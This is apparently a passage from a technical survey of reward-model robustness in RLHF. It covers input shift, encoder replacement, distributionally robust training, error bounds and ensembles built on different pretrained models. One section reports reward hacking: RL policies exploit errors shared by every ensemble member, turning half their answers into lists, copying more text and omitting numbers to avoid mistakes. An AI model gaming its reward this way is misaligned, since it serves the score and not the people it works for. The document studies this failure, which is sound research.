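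DIAL can also update a reward model as the policy changes. After each round of reinforcement learning, Wu and Choudhury sampled new responses and adapted the reward model to them. They used prompts for which the policy should clearly either comply or refuse, so they could check the true reward. Across three repetitions, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model.

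They support the method with a bound. If the reward can't change by more than K per unit of distance, then

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between source and target. Both errors refer to the same true reward, so the bound doesn't cover a target domain where people have different preferences.

The theorem uses W to measure the distance between the distributions of prompts and responses, which training can't change. DIAL instead reduces the distance between the distributions of feature vectors, and a small distance there doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose that good English answers have the feature value 1 and bad ones −1, while good Korean answers have −1 and bad ones 1. With equal numbers of each, the two distributions are identical, so the distance is zero, but a head that ranks every English pair correctly ranks every Korean pair wrongly.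 Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the encoder can learn such a shortcut, and suggest using more varied target data to counter it.

### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Both methods need a sample of the new texts. Distributionally robust training instead prepares for a whole set of possible shifts in advance. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, choose the reward model that minimises

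max over D of the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

where D ranges over all distributions of comparisons within a total variation distance ρ of the training data. This distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

In practice, the algorithm draws a batch of comparisons, computes the loss on each and shifts weight towards those with the highest loss. Suppose that five comparisons have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0. With equal weights of 0.2, the average loss is 0.6. If ρ = 0.2, the worst reweighting moves all the weight from the first comparison to the last, which doubles the last one's weight and raises the average to 0.98. The algorithm then updates the reward model with a gradient step on this weighted loss.

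Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on 400,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% with standard training to 72.9% at ρ = 0.2. The standard errors over five runs were 0.4 and 0.5 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on hard chat comparisons. Larger sets lowered the average to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1.

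A robust version of DPO gave clearer gains on one new dataset, MT-Bench, where accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4. On another, HHH-Alignment, ρ = 0.8 worked best. A developer who doesn't yet know what the new data will look like has no obvious way to choose ρ.

Their convergence theorem assumes a linear reward and a fixed feature map. It guarantees that the algorithm comes close to the lowest possible worst-case loss, but not that future comparisons will lie within ρ of the old ones. The algorithm only reweights existing comparisons, so it can't correct the toy model's error about C and D either.

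In principle, the robustness set can include label change. Each element of the distribution is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, so moving probability from "A chosen over B" to "B chosen over A" changes the labels but not the texts. If all comparisons are between A and B, and the probability of choosing A falls from 0.73 to 0.27 as in the toy model, the total variation distance is 0.46, so any set with ρ of at least 0.46 contains the new preferences.

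However, the robust solution only shrinks the reward difference towards zero, whereas discounting old labels would move the estimate towards the labellers' current preferences. When the set allows label changes, the worst case for a model that favours A is the lowest probability of choosing A within the set. The best reward difference therefore shrinks from 1 to about 0.5 at ρ = 0.1. From ρ = 0.23 upwards it is zero, and the model no longer ranks A above B.

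Mandal and colleagues mention preference drift as a motivation but don't test it. Their test datasets differ from the training data in prompts, responses and labellers at once, and none has labels collected at different times for the same comparisons. In the robust policy stage, which follows reward training, they consider only changes in the prompts and take the learned reward as given.

### A bound with an explicit mismatch term

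*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the error from input shift, which it calls "reward shift". The reward model was trained on one distribution of prompts and responses, and the policy now produces another. Despite the name, the true reward r* stays fixed, and the bound also treats the learned reward as fixed.

Let w be the density ratio, which is how much more common a prompt and response are under the current policy than in the reward model's training data. The average reward error under the policy equals the average of w × error over the training distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

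|average error under the policy| ≤ C × √(mean squared error in training), where C = √(average of w² in training)

If nothing has changed, w is 1 everywhere and C is 1. In the law firm example, legal prompts are 20 times as common as before and other prompts 0.61 times as common, so C is about 2.9. With rewards between 0 and 1, a root mean squared error of 0.1 in training could then become an average error of up to 0.29 in use. If the training data contained no legal prompts, C would be infinite.

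Tang and colleagues also bound C by the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for the policy. A developer can use the two factors to decide whether to collect comparisons on new prompts or on new responses. But the policy factor can grow very quickly with response length. Suppose each token independently multiplies the average of w² by 1.1. For a 100-token response, that average is about 13,800 and the factor is about 117. With a training error of 0.1, the bound is then far above 1, the largest possible error, so it provides no information.

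The full bound has two more terms. The first covers chance variation from evaluating a limited number of prompts and responses, and it shrinks as that number grows. The second covers bias in the estimated KL penalty. Developers often estimate this penalty from the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for each response, and they cut off extreme values to keep training stable, which biases the estimate. Neither this bias nor the reward-shift term disappears with more evaluation data.

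A developer can't easily compute the bound, because it requires the squared difference between the learned reward and r* in training. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise labels don't normally reveal this quantity.

Unlike the guarantee by Zhu and colleagues, the bound doesn't require a linear reward, but it has stricter data requirements. Tang and colleagues use only the probabilities of the responses, not their features, so their C is infinite for a policy that produces R4, the response that no labeller judged in the earlier example.

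### Does a pairwise preference model avoid the problem?

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the reward model with a pairwise preference model and looking for a policy whose responses people would prefer, on average, to those of any other policy. One advantage they claim is that a preference model is "essentially invariant" to the distribution of its training data. A reward model scores responses on a common scale that depends on which other responses were in its training data, and a preference model doesn't need such a scale.

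The argument works when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Suppose people choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each with probability 0.73. A reward model trained only on X against Y and Y against Z puts X one point above Y and two points above Z. It predicts that people choose X over Z with probability 0.88, but the true probability is 0.27. If the reward model is instead trained only on Y against Z and Z against X, it puts X two points below Y, so even the order of X and Y depends on which pairs are in the training data. A sufficiently flexible preference model trained on all three pairs reproduces all three probabilities, however often each pair appears.

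However, this advantage disappears when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. With unlimited data that cover the relevant differences, a reward model then also learns the right reward differences, regardless of how often each pair appears in the data.

The claim of invariance also assumes ideal representations, meaning that the preference model can represent the correct probability for every pair separately and has enough data to learn it. A real model uses one encoder and a limited set of parameters for all pairs, so fitting common pairs better can make it fit rare ones worse. It also has no direct evidence about pairs missing from its training data. If X against Z is missing, the model's prediction for that pair doesn't affect the loss. A model trained only on comparisons like A against B would have no labels showing how people judge the long answers C and D. Comparing two responses directly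 removes an error caused by forcing preferences onto a single scale, but it doesn't make up for poor coverage.

Munos and colleagues also consider a change in who gives the labels. In their example, three groups of labellers are almost equal in size, and the majority preferences form a cycle. If one group grows from slightly below a third to slightly above it, the policy that maximises the learned reward switches completely from one response to another. The policy derived from the preference model mixes all three responses, and their proportions change by only a few percentage points. But a preference model trained before the change would still predict the old probabilities, so the developer needs new labels for either policy.

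### Which changes each method allows

The table covers changes that occur after the developer has collected the original labels. An encoder change here means replacing the encoder of a finished reward model.

| Method | New prompts or responses | Changed encoder | Changed labelling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on paraphrases | Yes, for rewrites that preserve meaning; tests also show gains on some other transformations | Not addressed | No |
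| Sparse-autoencoder correction | Partly; weak on paraphrases | No; each reward model needs its own autoencoder | No |
| MetaRM | Yes, with unlabelled responses, but without a guarantee of the right order | Not addressed; the encoder changes only during training | No; it reuses the old labels |
| DIAL | Yes, with unlabelled texts, if matching features also match in quality | Not addressed; the encoder changes only during training | No; it assumes one true reward |
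| Distributionally robust RLHF | Yes, for reweightings of the training comparisons within ρ | No; the theory fixes the feature map | In principle, within ρ; not tested |
| Reward-shift bound | Yes, where the training data overlap with the new responses | Only if the developer knows the training error under the new encoder | No; r* is fixed |
| Pairwise preference model | Yes for new proportions of familiar pairs; no guarantee for unfamiliar pairs | Not addressed | No; it needs new labels |

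## Why the guarantee does not carry over to a changed encoder

The methods for input shift offer little help to a developer who replaces the encoder of a finished reward model, for example because a better language model has come out. The developer can keep the old reward head, fit a new one to the stored comparisons, or train the new encoder and a head together. Zhu and colleagues assume that φ is known and fixed, so their theorem can help only a developer who freezes the new encoder and refits the head. Even then, the theorem requires the labellers' reward to be linear in the new features.

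### Keeping the old head

Let φ be the old encoder, φ′ the new one, θ the labellers' true weights on the old features and θ̂ the learned weights. If both encoders output the same number of features, the error in the new score of a response is

θ̂ · φ′ − θ · φ = (θ̂ − θ) · φ + θ̂ · (φ′ − φ)

This is an elementary derivation that adds and subtracts θ̂ · φ, not a published theorem. The term (θ̂ − θ) · φ is the error the reward model already had, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate, at least in the directions they cover. The term θ̂ · (φ′ − φ) is the change in score caused by the new encoder, and more labels don't remove it. As θ̂ approaches θ, this term approaches θ · (φ′ − φ), which is zero only if the change in the features has no effect on the reward.

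The error in the predicted difference between two responses splits the same way, with the feature differences z and z′ in place of φ and φ′. In the toy model, response A has accuracy 3 and length 1, and response B has accuracy 2 and length 2, so z = (1, −1). If the new encoder swaps the two features, z′ = (−1, 1). Suppose the learned weights are (2.1, 0.9) instead of the true (2, 1). The error under the old encoder is 0.2, and the new encoder adds −2.4. With unlimited comparisons that cover both features, the error under the old encoder falls to zero, but the new encoder's contribution approaches −2. The model then scores A one point below B, when it should score A one point above.

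Over the training comparisons, the two parts give the bound

root mean squared error ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ + B √(average of ‖z′ − z‖²)

where B is the limit on the length of the weight vector. The guarantee for a fixed encoder controls only the Σ-norm. The other part can be very loose, because it treats every change in the features as if it pointed in the direction that affects the score most.

A developer can measure the effect of changing the encoder without labels by running the same texts through both encoders, applying the old head to both outputs, and checking whether the score differences between texts are the same. If they are, the new model behaves like the old one on those texts, including its mistakes. The test doesn't show whether either model agrees with the labellers, or how the new one would score other kinds of text.

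A large change in the scores isn't always harmful. If the new encoder doubles every feature, the predicted probability that labellers choose A rises from 0.73 to 0.88, but the order of the responses stays the same. The change in scores would affect reinforcement learning but not best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order.

Pessimism doesn't protect against a changed encoder. In the earlier example, responses E and G have (accuracy, length) features of (6, 2) and (2, 9) and true values of 8 and 7, and the learned weights are exactly right. The penalty is 0.5 for each unit of accuracy and 0.05 for each unit of length away from (2, 2). After the encoder swaps the two features, the formula treats G's length as accuracy and gives it 14 − 3.5 = 10.5, while E gets 4 − 0.2 = 3.8. The supposed lower bound on G's value is 3.5 points above its true value, and the policy picks the worse response.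 The true weights are still inside the confidence set, but the formula multiplies every weight vector in the set by the wrong features.

### Refitting the head

If the new features are an invertible linear transformation of the old ones, φ′ = Mφ, refitting the head to the old labels restores the old reward exactly. The weights (M⁻¹)ᵀθ give every response its old reward, and the developer can learn these weights from comparisons that cover the relevant directions.

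Suppose, for example, that the new encoder rotates the features and outputs (accuracy + length)/√2 and (length − accuracy)/√2. Response A now has the features (2.83, −1.41) and B has (2.83, 0). The old head scores them 4.24 and 5.66, which wrongly ranks B above A. A new head with weights (2.12, −0.71) restores the original scores of 7 and 6.

The guarantee also holds when the new encoder rotates the features. The covariance matrix Σ rotates with them, so the error bound and the coverage term keep their values, and no vector gets longer. Other invertible transformations can violate the limits the theorem relies on. For example, if the new encoder divides the accuracy feature by 10, the true weight on it rises from 2 to 20, which may exceed the limit B.

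Refitting fails when the new encoder merges accuracy with length. Suppose it outputs only their sum, which is 4 for both A and B. Every head, linear or not, must then give A and B the same score and predict a probability of 0.5, although labellers choose A 73% of the time. More labels for A and B would make the error clearer but could not correct it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) states the general rule that a head gives the same score to all responses with the same encoder features.

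Merging responses is sometimes harmless. An encoder that outputs the single number 2 × accuracy + length merges many responses, but a head with weight 1 recovers every true reward. Conversely, a linear head can fail even when the encoder keeps all the information. If the encoder outputs the square of accuracy instead of accuracy, no fixed weight gives the right reward for every response. A small neural network could undo the squaring, but Zhu and colleagues' main theorem doesn't cover such a head.

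These cases fit the same kind of split as before. Let θ̂′ be the refitted weights and θ′ the weights that refitting would approach with unlimited comparisons. The error in a reward difference is

θ̂′ · z′ − θ · z = (θ̂′ − θ′) · z′ + (θ′ · z′ − θ · z)

Collecting more comparisons shrinks only the error term that contains θ̂′ − θ′. The remaining error is zero if the new encoder only rotates the original encoder's output. For the encoder that outputs the sum, z′ is zero when A is compared with B, so no choice of head can remove the error of −1 on that comparison.

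### Does a richer encoder always help?

It might seem that a developer should simply choose the encoder that merges the fewest responses. Dong and colleagues argue that this can backfire when labellers disagree. They compare a reward model's average loss with that of an ideal predictor, which knows the pooled probability for every pair. The excess splits exactly into two parts:

- The embedding loss comes from differences in preference that the encoder hides by merging responses. For A and B under the encoder that outputs the sum, it is about 0.11.
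- The agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that a single score can't reproduce even with the distinctions the encoder keeps.

A richer encoder lowers the embedding loss, but it can raise the agreement cost by separating responses whose pooled preferences form a cycle. In one of the paper's examples, people prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. This cycle does not appear when the encoder merges the first and third responses, but it does when the encoder separates all three.

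However, the best head on the richer encoder can't do worse overall than the best head on the coarser one, because it can ignore the added detail. In the example, the best head under either encoder predicts 0.5 for every pair, and the excess loss is about 0.057 per pair of different responses. This loss counts as embedding loss under the coarse encoder and as agreement cost under the fine one.

In experiments on synthetic data and three preference datasets, Dong and colleagues found that the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. If each larger encoder keeps all the information in the smaller one, this pattern must come from limited data, restrictions on the head or imperfect training. These are real problems for a developer, but they do not justify preferring an encoder that discards information when labels are plentiful and the head is flexible.

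### Coverage under the new features

A refitted head can lack a guarantee even if the new encoder represents the true reward perfectly. In the earlier example with four responses, no labeller judged the best response, R4. The old encoder still connected R4 to the data through a feature that R4 shares with R1. With 100 comparisons, R4's coverage term relative to R3 is about 1.005.

Now suppose the new encoder gives each response a feature that is 1 for that response and 0 for the others. The weights (−0.9, −1, 0, 0.1) reproduce all four true rewards, so the encoder has lost no information. But R4's feature is zero in every stored comparison, which makes its coverage term infinite. Zhu and colleagues discuss this type of encoder as a special case, in which their bound holds without the added λ if the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through other responses. No stored comparison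 links R4 to another response, so the developer would need new labels, for instance on R4 against R3.

A developer who changes the encoder therefore has to recompute Σ and the average feature vector φ̄. The bound on the weight error also grows with the number of features. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) gives 4,096 features for the last layer of InstructGPT's reward model and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. Moving from the smaller number to the larger would raise the bound by a factor of about 1.7 for the same number of comparisons, other things being equal.

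The added features may also have nothing to do with quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) warns that a reward model can inherit such signals from the language model it is built on and amplify them. Suppose the new encoder outputs accuracy, length and the number of headings, and in every stored comparison the difference in headings equals the difference in accuracy. The weights (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) then predict the labels equally well, although the second set rewards headings and ignores accuracy. To tell them apart, the developer needs pairs in which the two differences are unequal.

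### Training the encoder and the head together

When a developer trains both the encoder φ and the weight vector on the preference data, φ is also an estimate. The confidence set of Zhu and colleagues contains only weight vectors for a single φ, so it leaves out other encoders that fit the same labels.

Suppose that no response in the training data has an accuracy above 4. One encoder outputs the true accuracy, and another outputs 4 for anything above 4. Their features are identical on the training texts, so the developer cannot tell which encoder is right, however many labels they collect on those texts. Answers C and D have accuracies of 5 and 2 and lengths of 1 and 6. With the true weights (2, 1), the first encoder gives C and D the correct scores of 11 and 10, while the second gives them 9 and 10. A developer using the second encoder would rank C and D wrongly even if they knew θ exactly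 and the confidence set were a single point.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the true parameters minimise the average loss even when the reward is not linear. In this example, though, the second encoder's parameters give the same minimum loss.

Joint training also undermines the proof's treatment of chance errors, which takes the feature differences as given. If the features are learned from the labels, they can correlate with those errors. For example, a flexible encoder might learn a turn of phrase that appears by chance in most of the chosen responses.

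A developer can keep the encoder independent of the labels used to fit the head by training the encoder on half of the comparisons, freezing it and fitting the head on the other half. The theorem then applies to the head if the true reward is linear in the frozen features. Joint training does not ensure this linearity, and only half of the labels are left to fit the head.

Another way out is to build the confidence set from whole reward functions, each with its own encoder and head. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, keep every reward function in their model class whose reward differences on the training comparisons are close to those of the learned one. To measure coverage, they take a coefficient from earlier work by Zhan and colleagues (2023) on general reward functions. Leaving out a cut-off at zero, it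 is the largest value, over all reward functions in the class, of

average error in the reward advantage of the target policy ÷ root mean squared error on training comparisons

The advantage is the reward of the target policy's responses minus the reward of a reference policy's responses. This definition does not require a fixed feature vector, but the coefficient is finite only if the class contains no function that fits the training comparisons and fails on the target policy's responses. If the class includes the encoder that cuts accuracy off at 4, and the target policy writes answers like C, the coefficient is infinite. A more flexible encoder adds more such functions to the class.

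### What replaces the assumption that the features are known

Learning can become intractable when the right features are unknown, even if they belong to a known class. *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2022) shows this for ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent explores an environment over several steps. Under a condition called linear completeness, which keeps value functions linear in the features when the agent plans one step further back, learning is tractable with known features but intractable in general when the agent knows only a class that contains the right ones. Learning with unknown features is tractable under a stronger condition, in which the environment's transitions have a low-rank structure. The result doesn't concern human comparisons, but it is a reason not to assume that a guarantee for known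 features extends to learned ones.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) analyses a reward model that is a neural network from input to output. It assumes that the true reward changes smoothly with the input, instead of assuming a known φ. Its bound on the policy's loss balances the error from limited data against the error from a network too small to represent the reward.

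The price is a very slow rate. For an input with d dimensions and smoothness β, the bound falls with the number of comparisons n as

n^(−β / (3(d + 2β)))

With 10 dimensions and β = 1, halving the bound takes about 69 billion (2^36) times as many comparisons. Luo and colleagues obtain a faster rate if the best response nearly always wins by a clear margin. In the limit of perfectly clear preferences, the factor of 69 billion falls to about 4,096.

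The theory also assumes that prompts are distributed continuously over a d-dimensional space of numbers, which isn't true of raw text. A developer could apply the theorem to the output of a pretrained encoder, but that encoder would again have to stay fixed, and d would be in the thousands.

**A shared map and diverse labellers.** Park and colleagues keep a pretrained encoder φ fixed and learn a map ψ on top of it, which compresses its d features into a much smaller number k. All labellers share the map, and labeller i has personal weights θ_i, so the reward is

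r_i(x, y) = θ_i · ψ(φ(x, y))

The developer learns ψ and all the personal weights together by maximum likelihood. With N labellers who each judge m pairs, the loss of a labeller's pessimistic policy is at most the coverage coefficient times

√( k log(𝒩/δ) / (N m) + (k + log(N/δ)) / m )

apart from a regularisation term and factors that depend on the range of the rewards. Here 𝒩 counts the reward functions in the class that differ noticeably from one another. The part divided by N m comes from learning the shared map, to which every labeller contributes. The part divided by m comes from the personal weights.

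Sharing the map between labellers can save many labels because there are fewer weights to fit. With 4,096 pretrained features and 1,000 labellers, a separate head for each labeller would require about 4.1 million weights in total. A shared linear map to 10 features, plus 10 weights per labeller, requires about 51,000. The developer can also freeze the learned map and fit only 10 weights for a new labeller.

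Instead of assuming that the k features are known, Park and colleagues make several other assumptions, including that the true rewards have the assumed form and that the labellers' weights point in sufficiently different directions. If all labellers had the weights (2, 1), their answers would reveal only the combination 2 × accuracy + length. A map that outputs only this number would work for all of them but not for a new labeller with weights (1, 2). If half the labellers had weights (1, 2) instead, the answers could reveal both features.

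The most demanding assumption is uniqueness. It requires two maps to be nearly the same on every text, up to a rotation, if they predict nearly the same rewards on average for one distribution of texts and a diverse set of labellers. The assumption therefore excludes the case of the two encoders that differ only above an accuracy of 4. Park and colleagues prove uniqueness for suitable linear maps when the pretrained features vary in every direction. It is much harder to justify for a flexible neural map, and a developer can't check it on texts that nobody has compared.

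Lee and colleagues describe each labeller by known characteristics u, such as age and education, and write the reward as uᵀ Θ φ(x, y). The matrix Θ has low rank, so only a few combinations of text features interact with a few combinations of personal characteristics. With 20 characteristics, 4,096 text features and rank 3, the number that governs the error bound falls from 81,920 to 12,348. Their method first estimates the relevant combinations, then applies pessimism within them, allowing for errors in the first step. The combinations therefore don't need to be known in advance, but φ is still a known, pretrained encoder.

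*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to allowing the encoder to change. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's original weight matrices unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. All labellers share one of the thin matrices, and each has their own version of the other. The adaptation can change layers inside the network, so the features can change too.

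The theory assumes that the reward has bounded first and second derivatives in the parameters, and that the full network can represent the true rewards. Even then, the resulting policies are near-optimal only up to a bias term, which depends on how much labellers' preferences differ and doesn't shrink to zero with more data. On comparisons of Reddit summaries, the method predicted 74.65% of the labels correctly with Llama 3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. These gains are small, and the experiments don't test whether the theory's assumptions hold.

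**Very wide networks.** *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) studies an algorithm that repeatedly chooses two options and learns from a person's preference between them. It gives a confidence bound on the reward difference between any two options, valid if the neural network is wide enough. The usual theory of such networks relies on the fact that each weight moves very little during training. The output h is then almost linear in the change of the weights w:

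h(x; w) ≈ h(x; w₀) + g(x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ denotes the initial weights and g(x) the gradient of the output at those weights. The gradient replaces φ and stays fixed. This theory therefore applies to a neural network if its features barely change, but a developer who trains an encoder on preference data hopes that they will change substantially.

*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) still uses this approach. It assumes a fully connected network that outputs zero for every option before training, and input vectors whose second half repeats the first. A developer can easily duplicate an input vector, but a reward model built on a pretrained language model has a different architecture and starts from the weights learned in pretraining.

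None of these results covers replacing the pretrained model itself. Park and colleagues' map takes the old encoder's features as input, and Liu and colleagues' matrices modify the old network's weights. A developer who switches to another language model has to train both again.

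## Reward models built on different pretrained models

A developer who switches to a newer language model usually keeps the stored comparisons and trains a new reward model on them. Even if the new reward model is as accurate as the old one on held-out comparisons, it may not be a safe replacement, because two encoders can match on every training text and differ elsewhere, as in the earlier example where one of them cut accuracy off at 4. Several research groups have measured how large such differences are by training reward models on the same comparisons with different pretrained models.

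### Changing only the pretraining seed

In *Helping or Herding?*, an early controlled test, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and determines which sample of the pretraining text the model is trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task on the same data, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

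Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit post summaries and the other of an assistant's answers. For the third, factual consistency in news summaries, the reward models learned from labels on individual examples.

On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on assistant answers, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. The models differed much more when picking the best of 16 responses from a policy. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same response, which would happen 6.25% of the time by chance.

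| Model size | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Answers, same pretraining | Answers, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

In every case, two models with different pretraining picked different responses more than half the time. However, the fine-tuning seed alone can cause much of this disagreement. Among the largest models, two that shared a pretrained network but had different fine-tuning seeds picked different summaries 43% of the time, compared with 60% for two with different pretraining.

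Two reward models can pick different responses without much harm if the responses are about equally good, so Eisenstein and colleagues also checked how other reward models scored the response that one had picked. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above a randomly drawn summary. The gain was 1.96 points under reward models with the same pretraining and 1.68 under those with different pretraining, where about a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared.

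Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more. During training on summaries, their rankings of the policy's responses became less correlated, most of all when the KL penalty was weak. The correlation was lower between models with different pretraining than between models with the same pretraining.

This experiment keeps the architecture, tokenizer, model size and source of pretraining text the same, so it comes close to isolating the effect of the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of putting a new head on a frozen encoder.

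### Averaging over several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can combine their scores in an ensemble so that one model's error counts for less. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, which either had different pretraining seeds or shared one pretrained model and had different fine-tuning seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The last two resemble pessimism, since they give a lower score to a response when the models disagree about it.

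Combining scores requires a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't provide. If one model scores two responses 7 and 6 and another scores them 107 and 106, the minimum comes from the first model for both responses. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls every model's scores towards zero.

A larger T5 reward model scored the results. With best-of-64 selection among summaries and the largest reward models, it rated the selected summary above one from the original policy in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model made the selection. This rose to 87.3% when the selection used the mean score of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90.0% with five models with different pretraining seeds. More cautious ways of combining the scores rarely did better than the mean.

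The benefit was larger in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The table shows the evaluator's average reward for policies trained to write helpful answers, with the mean score of the 220-million-parameter reward models as the training reward.

| KL coefficient β | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
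| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of ensemble hardly matters. With a weaker one, the evaluator's reward eventually falls, and using different pretraining seeds delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. With the largest reward models, ensembles built from different fine-tuning seeds performed much closer to those built from different pretraining seeds. At β = 0.01 on summaries, averaging over five fine-tuning seeds gave 2.36 and averaging over five pretraining seeds gave 2.37, compared with 1.73 for a single model.

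The evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may share their mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the language model PaLM 2 as a judge instead, ensembles still beat single reward models. But with this judge they also found more cases where further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

All members of an ensemble shared some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list form. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble of five reward models that differed in pretraining seed, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries became about twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward models scored factual consistency, the policy wrote short summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake.

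In each case the members agreed on a high score, so the spread of their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a response is good.

Ensembles address one gap in the theory, because their members have different encoders, while Zhu and colleagues' confidence set uses only one. Eisenstein and colleagues note that analytically computed uncertainty sets capture uncertainty in the reward estimated from a limited number of comparisons, but "not in the representations made available through pretraining". However, an ensemble has no guarantee comparable to the confidence set's, because nothing ensures that the true reward lies within the range of its five networks' estimates.

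### Changing the model family

A replacement language model rarely differs from the old one only in its seed. It usually has different pretraining data, and often a different size and tokenizer (the program that splits text into the units a language model reads). Reward models built on the two can then differ substantially in accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) compares reward models built from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same dataset, HelpSteer2, and a learning rate tuned separately for each model. Among models of similar size, the best one scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench than the Llama 3 model that developers most commonly choose.

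Part of the difference between models arises after pretraining. Ahrabian and colleagues compared reward models built on several versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language model. The reward model built on the version with no further training scored 72.9. The one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 83.2, and the one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example answers, scored 84.2. A developer who switches to a newly fine-tuned version of the same pretrained model therefore also changes the encoder.

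Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show whether two reward models favour different kinds of response to questions outside the benchmark. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such differences in ten open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, a family of language models from Google. They used 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead, and ranked possible one-word answers by their reward.

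Psychologists have compiled lists of words for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. When it was about the worst thing, these differences reversed. A model that gave certain words higher scores regardless of the question would not produce this reversal.

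The effect size, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, the distributions would overlap by about 84%. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. On average, the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3.

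These ten models alone don't show that the pretrained model is responsible, because they also differ in training data, training methods and size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 or 8 billion.

Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models before reward training. They used the relationship behind DPO, in which the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities acts as a reward. If p is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and q the probability that Llama gives to it, the difference log q − log p shows how much more likely the word is under Llama. But this difference can be very large for words that neither model would ever use, so they weighted it by the average probability:

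score = ½ (p + q) (log q − log p)

If Gemma answers with a word 20% of the time and Llama 60% of the time, the log difference is about 1.1 and the score is 0.44. For a meaningless string with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸, the log difference is 9.2, but the score is practically zero.

"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model. The Llama models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters and the Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion, so size alone is unlikely to explain the direction of the difference. Two small models that had only been pretrained also differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion words. This makes it plausible that the reward models inherited the difference, although Christian and colleagues don't identify how it passes from the word probabilities to the reward.

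### How much preference data reduces the difference

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and training settings for both. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, and then stayed roughly constant.

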